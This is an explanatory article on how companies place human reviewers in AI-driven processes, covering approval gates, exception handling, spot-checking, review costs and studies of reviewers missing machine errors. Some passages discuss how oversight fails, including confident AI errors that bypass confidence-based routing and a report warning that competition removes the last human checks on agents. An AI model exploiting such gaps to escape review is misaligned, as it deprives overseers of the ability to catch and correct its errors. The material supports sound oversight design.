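# Human approval, exception handling and spot-checking in AI-first business processes

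## What are the ways of placing people in an automated process?

Human review in an automated business process means people checking the decisions that software makes. A company that uses an AI system to pay invoices, settle insurance claims or answer customers has to decide what its staff still check. They can approve every case before it goes through, handle only the cases the system sends them, or inspect a sample once the work is done. The choice affects what the process costs, how fast it runs and which mistakes get through. Some people who design these processes regard human review as a delay that a company should remove, while others see it as the main way a company learns that its system is wrong.

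### The four arrangements

Three features distinguish the common arrangements: whether the person acts before or after the decision takes effect, which cases the person acts on, and who picks those cases. For example, a decision to pay an invoice takes effect when the money leaves the bank account, and a reply to a customer takes effect when the system sends it.

| Arrangement | When the person acts | On which cases | Who picks them |
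|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop approval | Before; the case waits | Every case | Nobody; all cases go to a person |
| Human-on-the-loop supervision | While the system runs, with the power to step in | Any case that catches the watcher's attention | The person watching |
| Exception handling | Before; the case waits | Only the cases sent to people | The system, or a rule |
| Spot-checking | Usually after | A sample | Whoever draws the sample, often at random |

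The first two rows have similar names but differ in what happens when the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate, because the process produces nothing until they act, and the person on the loop to a switch, because the process runs by default and they can stop or redirect it. A compulsory sign-off is therefore a gate, however routine it has become, while a two-hour window in which someone may veto a payment is a switch. The two can look nearly the same on a screen, but if the reviewer is off sick, a process with a gate leaves the day's invoices unpaid, while one with a switch pays them all without review.

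*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring together with intervening. The interventions it lists range from correcting one output to halting the process or redesigning the system. An employee who can watch a dashboard but cannot intervene is therefore not a supervisor in this sense.

Exception handling holds some cases for a person and leaves the rest to straight-through processing, which means that the system handles a case from start to finish with no manual step. The share of cases that people never touch is the automation rate. Under full approval this rate is zero, even if the AI does all the work and the reviewer only clicks. Exception handling is unusual in the last column of the table, because when the AI's own confidence determines which cases reach a person, the AI helps to select which of its work people check.

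Spot-checking can change how a system handles later cases, but it comes too late to change the decision being checked. Baum and Laux class this kind of periodic review as "asynchronous". In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months following a university course where 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Eight tutors each read at least five logged conversations a week and wrote feedback on the assistant's answers. By the time a tutor found a bad answer, the student had already read it, so the feedback could only improve later answers. The course team used it to update the model just once in the three months.

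Baum and Laux distinguish a check before the fact from one after it by whether the person can step in before the output takes effect. If a company holds back a sample of payments until someone has read them, those payments are checked before the fact, even if the reading takes a week. Baum and Laux also describe a role that the table leaves out, "anticipatory" involvement, in which a person sets limits before the system runs and revises them based on what it does. The other arrangements depend on this role too, because someone has to choose the confidence score below which a case goes to a reviewer, or the size of the monthly sample.

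### Where they come from

"Human in the loop" started as an engineering term. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced it to work on control systems, especially for aiming missiles, and the earliest clear use in print they found is in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory. The loop was a control loop, in which a machine measures and corrects its own error, and the human was one of its components. Engineers found this component awkward because people change how they respond as the task changes. A 1954 paper that Anderson and Fort quote recommended giving the operator a job "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". The idea of a person who monitors the machine for safety existed in the same years but was separate.

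"Human on the loop" is a much newer term. Anderson and Fort's first example dates from 2000 and concerns touch-feedback devices; by 2011 the phrase described people monitoring the planning of drone missions. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Union gave both terms new meanings. Under its definitions, a human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, while a human on the loop monitors the system and intervenes in its design cycle. The European Commission lists both as ways of overseeing AI, along with "human-in-command", where people decide whether and when to use the system. Being able to intervene in every decision is weaker than having to approve every decision, so it is worth asking a supplier who promises "a human in the loop" whether they are offering a gate, where a person must approve each decision, or a switch, which only lets a person intervene.

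The supervisor's role is not new. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that fifteen years of automation had created more and more jobs in which operators have very high responsibility but very little to do.

Exception handling has a separate origin in office management. Frederick W. Taylor's *Shop Management* (1903), an early text on running factories, describes a manager swamped by letters and reports who initials each one because he believes this keeps him in touch with the business. Taylor's remedy, the "exception principle", was to give the manager only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked the especially good and especially bad departures from past averages or standards. This left the manager time for policy and for judging the people under him. Companies that apply the idea to AI tend to leave out two details: Taylor's summaries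 still covered every element of the business, so the manager saw ordinary results as well as exceptions, and the assistant who marked the exceptions had not done the work in the reports.

The third strand comes from finance, where processing a payment used to involve several departments. A clerk typed the order into the bank's system, and a supervisor confirmed the match before the money moved. From the 1990s, banks and brokers pursued straight-through processing, in which a correctly formatted instruction goes from entry to settlement without manual handling. Payments went to an exception queue for manual repair when information was missing, when the sender had written a name and address where the system needed a code, or when the amount or currency fell outside the bank's rules. Software can test for most of these faults with certainty, for example by checking whether a code is present.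 An AI system that reads a scanned invoice can only estimate whether it has interpreted the document correctly, so its exception queue is less certain than the banks' was.

### What "AI-first" adds

In ordinary automation, a company starts with the process its staff already carry out and hands steps to software one by one, as someone makes the case for each. The designers of an AI-first process instead assume that AI does every step, and they add people only where they can give a reason.

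Paul Cheek, who teaches entrepreneurship at MIT, argues that firms should reserve people's time for situations where human abilities are necessary and where delegating to AI could do harm even with guardrails, because, he says, approval steps slow companies down. He concedes that auditing a newly deployed agent can at first take longer than doing its work. The argument appears in *'No One Works Here' urges firms to replace human bottlenecks* (2026), an excerpt from his book on what he calls AI-driven enterprises.

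The reversal matters most when nobody knows how often the AI is wrong. In that case, a company following the older default keeps the human reviewer, while an AI-first company removes the reviewer because nobody can point to errors that would justify the role. But human review is one of the main sources of evidence about errors, so a company that drops it loses some of the evidence it would need to justify bringing it back.

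It is hard to say how many firms have gone this far. Deloitte, a consultancy that sells advice on such changes, reported in 2026 that a third of organisations were using AI to deeply transform core processes or business models, and that another third were redesigning key processes around it. Those figures measure ambition and activity, not how many approval steps firms removed.

### One invoice, four ways

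Invoice processing at a hypothetical company illustrates the differences between the arrangements. The company's AI system reads each supplier invoice, matches it to an order, assigns it to an account and schedules the payment.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Invoices | 10,000 a month, or 500 on each of 20 working days |
| Invoices the AI processes wrongly | 2%, or 200 a month (10 a day) |
| Loss from each error that takes effect | $400 |
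| One human review | 6 minutes, $4 |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 0.7 |

These numbers are hypothetical. They are round to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, and readers can replace them with real figures. The example also assumes that reviewers never reject a correct invoice, which overstates their accuracy.

The detection rate, *d*, is the share of the wrong cases put in front of a reviewer that the reviewer notices. At 0.7, a reviewer who sees the day's ten wrong invoices will notice seven on average and approve the other three. Those three are escaped errors, meaning wrong decisions that take effect because no check caught them. An error can therefore escape because nobody reviewed the case or because the reviewer missed it. Faas and colleagues, following Baum and Laux, say that a gate where people pass cases through as a matter of routine provides no oversight. In this example, such a gate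 would have a *d* close to zero.

For exception handling, a company can use the confidence scores that many AI systems attach to their outputs to decide which cases go to people. These scores are well calibrated if they match how often the outputs are right, so that nine in ten cases scored 90% are correct. Suppose the invoice system is perfectly calibrated and scores 8,000 invoices at 99% and the other 2,000 at 94%. Then 80 of the first group and 120 of the second are wrong, which accounts for the month's 200 errors. If the company sends only the lower-scored group to people, nobody will see the 80 errors in the other group. These are confident errors, meaning wrong outputs that the system scores as reliable. They occur even with perfect calibration because calibrated scores indicate how many errors to expect in a group, but not which invoices are wrong.

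Suppose a packaging supplier bills the company $400 and the company pays. Two weeks later, a clerk at the supplier sends the same bill again with an extra letter in the reference number. The AI reads every field correctly, finds no earlier invoice under that number, scores the case at 99% and schedules a second payment for that evening.

Under human-in-the-loop approval, the invoice waits in a queue with the day's other 499 until a reviewer has spent six minutes checking it. If she looks up recent payments to the supplier, she sees the duplicate and rejects it. With a 70% detection rate, she misses the duplicate in the other 30% of cases and approves the invoice. The company then pays the $400, and the record names her as the approver.

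Under human-on-the-loop supervision, the payment goes out in the evening unless someone stops it. A supervisor watches a screen of the day's totals and can pull any payment before then. She has no reason to open a $400 bill from a regular supplier. She may catch it if she happens to have that supplier's account open for something else, but the 0.7 applies only to invoices she examines.

If the company instead uses exception handling, people review every invoice that scores below 95% or exceeds $5,000. The duplicate meets neither condition, so it goes through without review. If a smudged scan had lowered its score to 80%, the invoice would have gone to a reviewer, who would have had the same 70% chance of catching the error. In this case, whether anyone reviews the invoice depends on its print quality, which is unrelated to the error.

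With spot-checking, the company pays the duplicate invoice before anyone reviews it. The following month, an auditor draws a random sample of paid invoices, and if the duplicate is among them, she may notice it. The example still counts the $400 as lost if she does, although a real supplier might well return it. But the company learns that re-sent bills get past its system, and it can search for others.

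Few companies would pick just one of these. Bhasker (2026), in *The Accelerated Swivel Chair*, an opinion piece by a sceptic of human-in-the-loop designs, argues that most enterprise systems sold as autonomous still have several layers of human control, with people deciding the high-risk cases, handling the escalated ones and sampling the rest. She gives no count, but combining them is reasonable. Baum and Laux make the same point with a self-driving car whose driver has three different roles. The driver must confirm each lane change, can override the choice of route, and cannot react in time to emergency braking but may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

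The accounts department could combine these methods by having a manager approve everything above $5,000, reviewers check the low-scored invoices, a supervisor halt the evening payments when necessary, and an auditor sample what the system has paid. The duplicate invoice gets past the first three checks. If the auditor finds it, the manager can add a rule that holds any invoice matching a recent payment to the same supplier for the same amount. The rule will hold the next re-sent bill for a person to review, but it will also hold every legitimate monthly charge that repeats, and each review takes six minutes.

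## Why does human review become a bottleneck, and when is it worth its cost?

At six minutes per invoice, checking all 500 invoices that the company in the example receives each day takes 50 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 6.25 people. If the number of invoices doubles, the AI system can handle the extra work with more computing power, but the company has to find another 6.25 reviewers. Most of their reviews don't change what the company pays. Of 10,000 invoices reviewed in a month, 9,800 were already right and 60 are wrong but passed by the reviewer, so only 140 reviews change the outcome.

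### The case for removing people

Cheek argues that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that keep a person in the loop for decisions a machine could already have made. In one of his examples, a modern car detects that traffic has stopped two vehicles ahead and starts braking before the driver has seen anything, so requiring the driver's approval would make the car more dangerous. Cheek does not apply this to every decision, and he calls the same logic terrifying for launching nuclear missiles. But most companies are deciding on prices, delivery routes and replies to customers, and he thinks the time people spend arranging meetings and reaching agreement on these makes nothing safer.

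He also explains why companies have so many approval steps. They built hierarchies because one manager could not direct a thousand people, and departments because nobody could know everything. A request for a decision therefore passes up through several summaries and meetings, and the market may have changed by the time the answer comes back. If he is right, some approval steps exist because information used to move slowly and had little to do with catching errors, so a company could drop them without losing a safeguard.

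His main caveat is the extra auditing that a new agent needs, which he calls the "reliability tax". He describes the delay as a J-curve, in which the process gets slower and riskier before it gets fast. In his account, the winners are the companies that push through this stage until they trust the agent to work alone.

Emergency braking suits his argument unusually well, because a one-second delay can cause a crash and a driver can add almost nothing in that second. A supplier's invoice, by contrast, may not be due for weeks, leaving time for review. The J-curve doesn't explain how a company can tell that it is past the initial decline. Audits justify an agent's autonomy only if they show that it is right often enough, and people can come to trust an agent without that evidence.

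Anthropic has measured how users' trust in its programming agent, Claude Code, changes with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for beginners. Some of them seem to have switched from approving each action to supervising the agent as it works. The figures do not show whether the agent had become reliable enough to justify the change.

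### How one slow step limits the gain

The arithmetic behind the bottleneck argument comes from computing. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl examined how much faster a calculation could run if only part of it could be divided among several processors. The result, now called Amdahl's law, applies to any sequence of steps in which some get faster and others do not:

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

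Here *h* is the share of the original time that goes to the step that stays the same, and *s* is how many times faster everything else becomes. Suppose staff used to spend 30 minutes on an invoice, six of them on the final review, so *h* is 0.2. An AI system then does the other 24 minutes of work ten times faster, in 2.4 minutes. The invoice now takes 8.4 minutes, which is 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI took no time, the six minutes of review would remain, so the process could never be more than five times faster.

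The law also explains why the pressure on reviewers grows as the AI improves. Review takes up 71% of the time in the faster process, compared with 20% before. Making the AI twice as fast again would raise the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.2, while halving the review to three minutes would raise it to 5.6. A manager who wants a faster process will therefore try to shorten the review first, whatever its purpose.

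*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies this reasoning to companies that use AI agents to develop new AI. Each human step that such a company hands over to agents speeds up its work more than the last one did, so the company gives up more and more speed by keeping the steps that remain. Cheek treats this as a reason to remove people, but Pistillo and colleagues see it as a danger. They expect competition to push companies into removing the last human checks while nobody can guarantee that the agents are trustworthy.

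Amdahl's law describes how long one case takes from start to finish. A company can still handle more cases by hiring more reviewers to work in parallel. The calculation also assumes that review still takes six minutes, which is wrong if the AI produces longer or more complicated work than people did. It also leaves out waiting time, and an invoice that needs six minutes of review may first spend two hours in a queue.

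### Why the queue grows faster than the work

A reviewer with slightly less work than she can handle will still have a queue, because invoices do not arrive at even intervals and some take longer to check than others. Time she spends idle in a quiet half-hour is lost, and she cannot use it to deal with the rush that follows. The standard formula for one reviewer gives the average wait before a review starts:

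mean wait = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × review time

The load, *ρ*, is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming work fills. The formula assumes that invoices arrive at random, that she reviews them in order, and that review times vary a good deal, with many short reviews and a few long ones.

| Load on the reviewer | Average wait for a six-minute review |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes |
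| 90% | 54 minutes |
| 95% | 114 minutes |
| 99% | 594 minutes, or almost 10 hours |

When reviewers go from being busy 80% of the time to 95%, their work increases by less than a fifth, but the wait becomes nearly five times as long. Keeping everybody busy all day therefore looks efficient on a budget but causes long delays, and reviewers who have enough slack to respond quickly will look underused.

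The company needs 6.25 reviewers a day, so it has to employ at least seven. Six would have 48 hours of capacity for 50 hours of work, and the backlog would grow by 20 invoices every day. Seven would be busy 89% of the time. If each reviewer has her own tray of invoices, the formula gives an average wait of 50 minutes. If all seven take the next invoice from one shared queue, the version of the formula for several reviewers gives a wait of about six minutes, because no invoice sits behind a slow case while another reviewer is free. Less variation in review times also shortens the wait. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average wait with separate trays would halve.

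Part of the delay that people blame on human review comes from how the company organises it. A company that sends each invoice to one named approver could cut most of the waiting by changing how it assigns them, without dropping any checks. This stops working when invoices arrive faster than the reviewers can check them. If the number of invoices doubles and the company still has seven reviewers, it falls behind by 440 invoices a day and has to hire, review faster or review less.

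### What happened when programmers sped up

Software development offers the best evidence on what companies do in that position, because its tools record every step. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before somebody merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed this process at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

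The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI's contribution to this rise is harder to determine because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. In their main analysis, which compares developers with colleagues in the same months, He et al. estimate that AI use made a developer about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. Two stricter methods gave smaller and statistically weaker effects.

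Reviewers had to handle the increase whatever its cause. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| At least one automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
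| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra load by approving roughly twice as many without comment. The figures do not prove that reviewers stopped looking, since a reviewer may read code carefully and have no comments. But they are also no evidence that reviewers found a way to examine twice as much code in the same depth.

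Delays at the company at first rose as the queueing formula predicts. He and colleagues measured the time, from the start of work to the end, that only the slowest tenth of pull requests exceeded. It rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours and later fell. For pull requests that received a human review with comments, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because the company sent fewer changes through careful review and, late in the period, began letting AI review and approve some of them automatically.

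The results on quality give Cheek some support. A "revert" is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because something went wrong. Reverts per developer rose, but more slowly than pull requests, so their share of the total fell slightly. After He and colleagues adjusted for how busy developers were, developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. If human reviewers had been catching many obvious faults, the share of reverts and the relative likelihood of bug fixes should have risen when people read less of the code.

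These figures are weak evidence of safety, though, because reverts and quick fixes count only the faults that somebody noticed soon after the merge, and faults are less likely to be noticed when fewer people read the code. He and his colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower damage. They also chose an unusually favourable setting, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, and they regard the gains there as an upper bound.

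Studies disagree about whether each piece of AI-written code takes longer to review. At He and colleagues' company, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, although they needed no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones on average, although pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. One explanation it offers is that people give agents smaller, more clearly defined tasks. Differences in the tasks studied probably explain much of the disagreement. A modest difference in review time per item also affects the total review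 work less than a tripling of the number of items.

The retreat from human review extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this share stayed level. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests. Weighting the figures by contributor removed that gap, which suggests that a few prolific people produced it. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made jointly by a person and an AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review.

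### The idle agents at Anthropic

Claude sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting for a human, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study Anthropic published about its own workforce in October 2026. The figure is often repeated, and it seems to show how much of AI's time people waste. Pistillo and colleagues quote the study's wording, "around 80% idly waiting for human input". The Fortune article *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) correctly reports the figure as a share of elapsed session time, but the summary line published with it turns the figure into a share of delays.

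If Claude's sessions do spend 80% of their time waiting for human input, Amdahl's law implies that making Claude infinitely fast would speed them up only 1.25 times, while removing the waiting would speed them up five times. But human input can also be an answer to a question or the next instruction, and removing reviewers would not eliminate the wait for those.

An idle agent is also much less of a problem than an idle employee, because nobody pays it a salary while it waits. In the commentary *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026), a software engineer who writes about system failures, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A person who starts five agents and returns to each in turn will leave most of them waiting most of the time, but may still get more done than with one.

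Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists the results by department. Marketing staff would need 12 hours, lawyers and policy staff 26, and finance and accounting staff 43, which is more than a normal working week. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. Much of this text is presumably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, so the estimate does not measure the time that review requires. But in most of these jobs, a company could not have employees read all their agents' output, however much it was willing to spend.

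### When a review pays for itself

Neither a long queue nor an idle agent shows that a review is a waste. That depends on what the review prevents. The expected benefit of checking one case is the chance that it is wrong (*p*), multiplied by the detection rate (*d*) and by the loss if the error takes effect (*L*). The cost is the reviewer's time (*c*) plus whatever the delay costs. A company should therefore review a case if:

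*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + cost of delay

In the invoice example, an average review prevents $5.60 of losses (2% × 0.7 × $400) and costs $4. Leaving delay aside, reviewing everything costs $40,000 a month and prevents $56,000 of losses, a net gain of $16,000. The other $24,000 of losses still occurs because reviewers miss 60 wrong invoices. Review breaks even at an error rate of 1.43% ($4 ÷ (0.7 × $400)).

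The company is only slightly above that point, so moderate changes in the inputs can reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | Losses prevented by reviewing everything | Cost of review | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $56,000 | $40,000 | +$16,000 |
| AI error rate falls to 1% | $28,000 | $40,000 | −$12,000 |
| Detection rate falls to 0.4 | $32,000 | $40,000 | −$8,000 |
| Loss per error rises to $4,000 | $560,000 | $40,000 | +$520,000 |

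The second row gives the main economic argument for removing review. As an AI system improves, each review prevents fewer errors on average, so a check that used to pay for itself stops doing so even though the reviewers are as good as ever. The third row matters because detection rates can fall as errors become rarer. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer has to catch at least half of the errors in the work she reviews to cover her cost. The last row shows why the same company might sensibly require a person's approval before paying large bills.

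Delay weakens the case for review by varying amounts. Reviewing every invoice leaves a margin of $1.60 per invoice, so it remains worthwhile as long as delay costs less than that on average. A two-hour wait costs practically nothing on a bill due in three weeks. But if a supplier takes 2% off a $400 bill for immediate payment, missing the discount costs $8, and if review made the company miss it on one bill in five, the margin would be gone. When a customer is waiting in an online chat, the delay might cost more than the error.

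Each case in a busy queue also delays the ones behind it. Under the assumptions of the single-reviewer formula, adding one invoice at 80% load increases the total waiting time of other invoices by about two hours. At 95% load, the increase is about 38 hours. When the reviewer is close to full load, removing the cases that least need checking therefore shortens the wait for the rest.

That requires a way to tell the cases apart, because the rule applies to each case separately and the 2% is only an average. If a company can identify the riskier invoices, exception handling may work better than reviewing all of the invoices or none of them.

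The rule's weakness is that a company rarely knows *p* without checking. Suppose managers believe the error rate is 1% when it is really 2%. They calculate that review loses $12,000 a month, so they drop it. Review was actually gaining them $16,000 a month, and they are unlikely to find out unless they keep checking at least a sample.

*L* can also be hard to estimate. An accountant can put a figure on a duplicate payment much more easily than on a lost customer or an unfairly refused claim. Part of the loss may fall on someone else, too. A company that wrongly rejects a valid insurance claim saves money unless the claimant complains, so a rule based only on the company's own losses would lead to too little review.

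### What happens to the value of checking

In two recent lines of economic theory, human checking becomes more valuable because AI makes the work around it cheap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini et al., 2026) sets out one of them. In its model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. The amount of work machines can do then outgrows what people can afford to check. Companies have a reason to use the unchecked work anyway, since they get the benefit immediately and other people may bear some of the harm.

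Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb's model of "O-ring automation" multiplies the qualities of all the steps in making a product to get the quality of the whole, so one bad step can ruin everything. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If the automated steps have a combined quality of 0.8, raising the remaining human step from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 0.04 to the quality of the whole. If automation improves the other steps to 0.98, the same human improvement adds 0.049. Automation also gives people more time for the remaining steps, so they can do them better. For an accounts department, this would mean using some of the time saved on data entry to make reviews more thorough.

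This is compatible with the break-even rule, in which a better AI makes human review less valuable, because the two apply to different kinds of work. Deciding whether the company needs a new supplier is a step of its own, and it becomes more important as the rest of the process improves. Checking whether the AI copied an amount correctly only corrects errors in another step, so it loses value as those errors become rarer. Many review jobs include both, so a company that ends a review because the AI now reads invoices well may also lose the person who would have questioned why it was buying so much packaging.

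Both theories are models, and neither measures how much checking a particular company should do. The evidence from software fits Catalini and co-authors' prediction about what companies do under pressure. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending per developer on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 in nine months, while the typical reviewer commented on no more code than before.

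### Would faster review produce more?

A review step limits output only if the steps after it could handle more. In the invoice example, review does not limit output, because the number of invoices depends on suppliers and the company makes its payments once a day, in the evening. Cutting the average wait from 114 minutes to 24 would get a few late arrivals into that day's payments, but the company would still pay the same invoices over the month. Removing the reviewers might save wages, and the break-even rule can show whether that is worthwhile.

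Even in software companies, gains from AI shrink before they reach customers, though faster review should matter more there because these companies can always write more software. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but raised releases, the finished versions that users can install, by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to a September 2026 account from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Human review could explain part of the gap between code and releases, but it can hardly explain the gap between releases and downloads, which depends on whether people want the software.

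Handing the review to another AI does not necessarily remove the bottleneck either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study of developers, found no support for the idea that AI review solves the problem of too many pull requests. The interviews suggested that developers turn to AI reviewers because they already have too much to read.

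Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, describes a night in which AI agents added features to his phone app with no human reviewer. One AI approved the plans and two others reviewed the code. They finished 11 features in 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only 26% of that time. According to his log, the rest went to things such as running tests, building the app, checking it on a simulated phone and idling. After some changes to the set-up, the next run produced twice as many features. This is one programmer's record of one night, and he used an AI to analyse it, but it is a useful comparison with Anthropic's 80% because it shows that agents can spend most of their time waiting even without a human reviewer.

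Wilmers and colleagues, by contrast, report that as Anthropic's staff adopted AI agents, the company closed more sales per salesperson, processed more contracts and produced more code. A closed sale is much closer to a final result than a merged pull request is. However, Anthropic sells the tools its staff used, and the figures do not separate the effect of faster review from that of faster drafting.

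A company can test whether review is the bottleneck by adding reviewers for a few weeks and counting how much work reaches customers, rather than how many cases the reviewers clear. If deliveries rise, review was the constraint, and the company can compare the value of the extra output with the cost of more staff or the errors that fewer checks would miss. If the backlog moves to a later step, such as testing or the legal department, removing the reviewers would also have moved it there, while letting through the errors they catch.

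## How well do people catch a machine's errors?

The invoice example assumes that reviewers notice 70% of the wrong invoices they see. Real reviewers can do much worse, and their working conditions matter as well as their skill. A reviewer may miss an error because errors are rare, or because she trusts the machine, has been checking for hours, is in a hurry, or can't see the information she needs. A company has to know which of these causes it is dealing with, since a rest break helps a tired reviewer but not one who lacks information.

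### Trusting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research in aviation and monitoring found it in two forms, overlooking problems that the system fails to flag and following advice that is wrong. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the screen design and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

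The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how 27 radiologists responded to wrong advice. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms, and each mammogram came with a suggestion that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
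|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group missed more than half of the planted errors. The gap between the columns overstates the harm of using AI rather than working without it, because the AI's correct suggestions presumably helped.

However, doctors do not always adopt what an AI tells them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. These doctors also took histories and examined patients, so they had their own evidence. The trial did not test whether they would have noticed a wrong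 suggestion.

Accepting the machine's answer can also be a reasonable way to save effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a reviewer who can either follow the machine or make the effort to be certain of the right answer. The reviewer checks only if the effort, as a share of what a right answer is worth to them, is smaller than the chance that the machine is wrong. If the machine is wrong on 2% of invoices, the effort of checking one must be less than 2% of that value. In the model, the reviewer therefore checks a more accurate machine less, and their joint decisions can become less accurate as the machine improves.

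To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international skills survey, so he knew each candidate's actual score. He randomly assigned recruiters no AI, a perfect AI, or one that was right about 85% or about 75% of the time. He told them how accurate their AI was and paid a bonus of up to $20 for accurate judgments. Recruiters with the 85% system judged less accurately than those with the 75% system, spent less time on each application and followed the recommendation more often. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference, whereas experience had partly protected the radiologists.

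This doesn't mean a company should buy a worse AI to keep its reviewers attentive. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better system would have been right about 85% of the time, and the comparison between the two groups doesn't show whether either did better than that. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, asks whether the human and the AI might do better together if the human didn't pay attention.

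### Long watches and rare errors

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move in small steps around a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional double step. The share of double steps they reported fell by roughly 10 to 15% within half an hour, then kept falling more slowly. They knew what to look for, so the decline came from lapses in attention.

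A recent experiment with an AI agent found a steeper drop. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before each action, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed these requests. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the request on the screen. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

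Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. But low stakes alone can't easily explain the drop within a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start. Tiredness, growing trust or both could have caused the drop, and the study does not separate their effects.

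Professionals who check real cases may be less affected by tiredness. In English breast screening, two people read each mammogram. In a trial of about 1.2 million women, published in 2016, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had some second readers go through the batch in a different order from the first reader, so that the two would be most tired on different cases. This made no difference to the number of cancers they found.

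Rare errors are hard to catch, even for someone who is rested and not relying on a machine. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in cluttered pictures similar to X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who almost never find anything get used to answering "no" and stop searching sooner.

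An accounts reviewer who compares the same four fields every time may suffer less from this than someone scanning a picture. But if the effect carries over at all, improving the AI makes reviewers worse at finding the errors that remain. Suppose the invoice system's error rate falls from 2% to 1% and the detection rate slips from 0.7 to 0.6 as a result. The value of an average review then falls from $5.60 to $2.40. If the detection rate had stayed at 0.7, it would have fallen to $2.80.

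### Too little time or information

Halving the invoice review to three minutes would make the whole process much faster, but it would probably also lower the detection rate. Some evidence comes from patent examiners, who search earlier documents to decide whether an invention is new. When examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research showing that they then search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. The loss of time is a plausible cause, because promoted examiners are also more experienced, which should improve their decisions.

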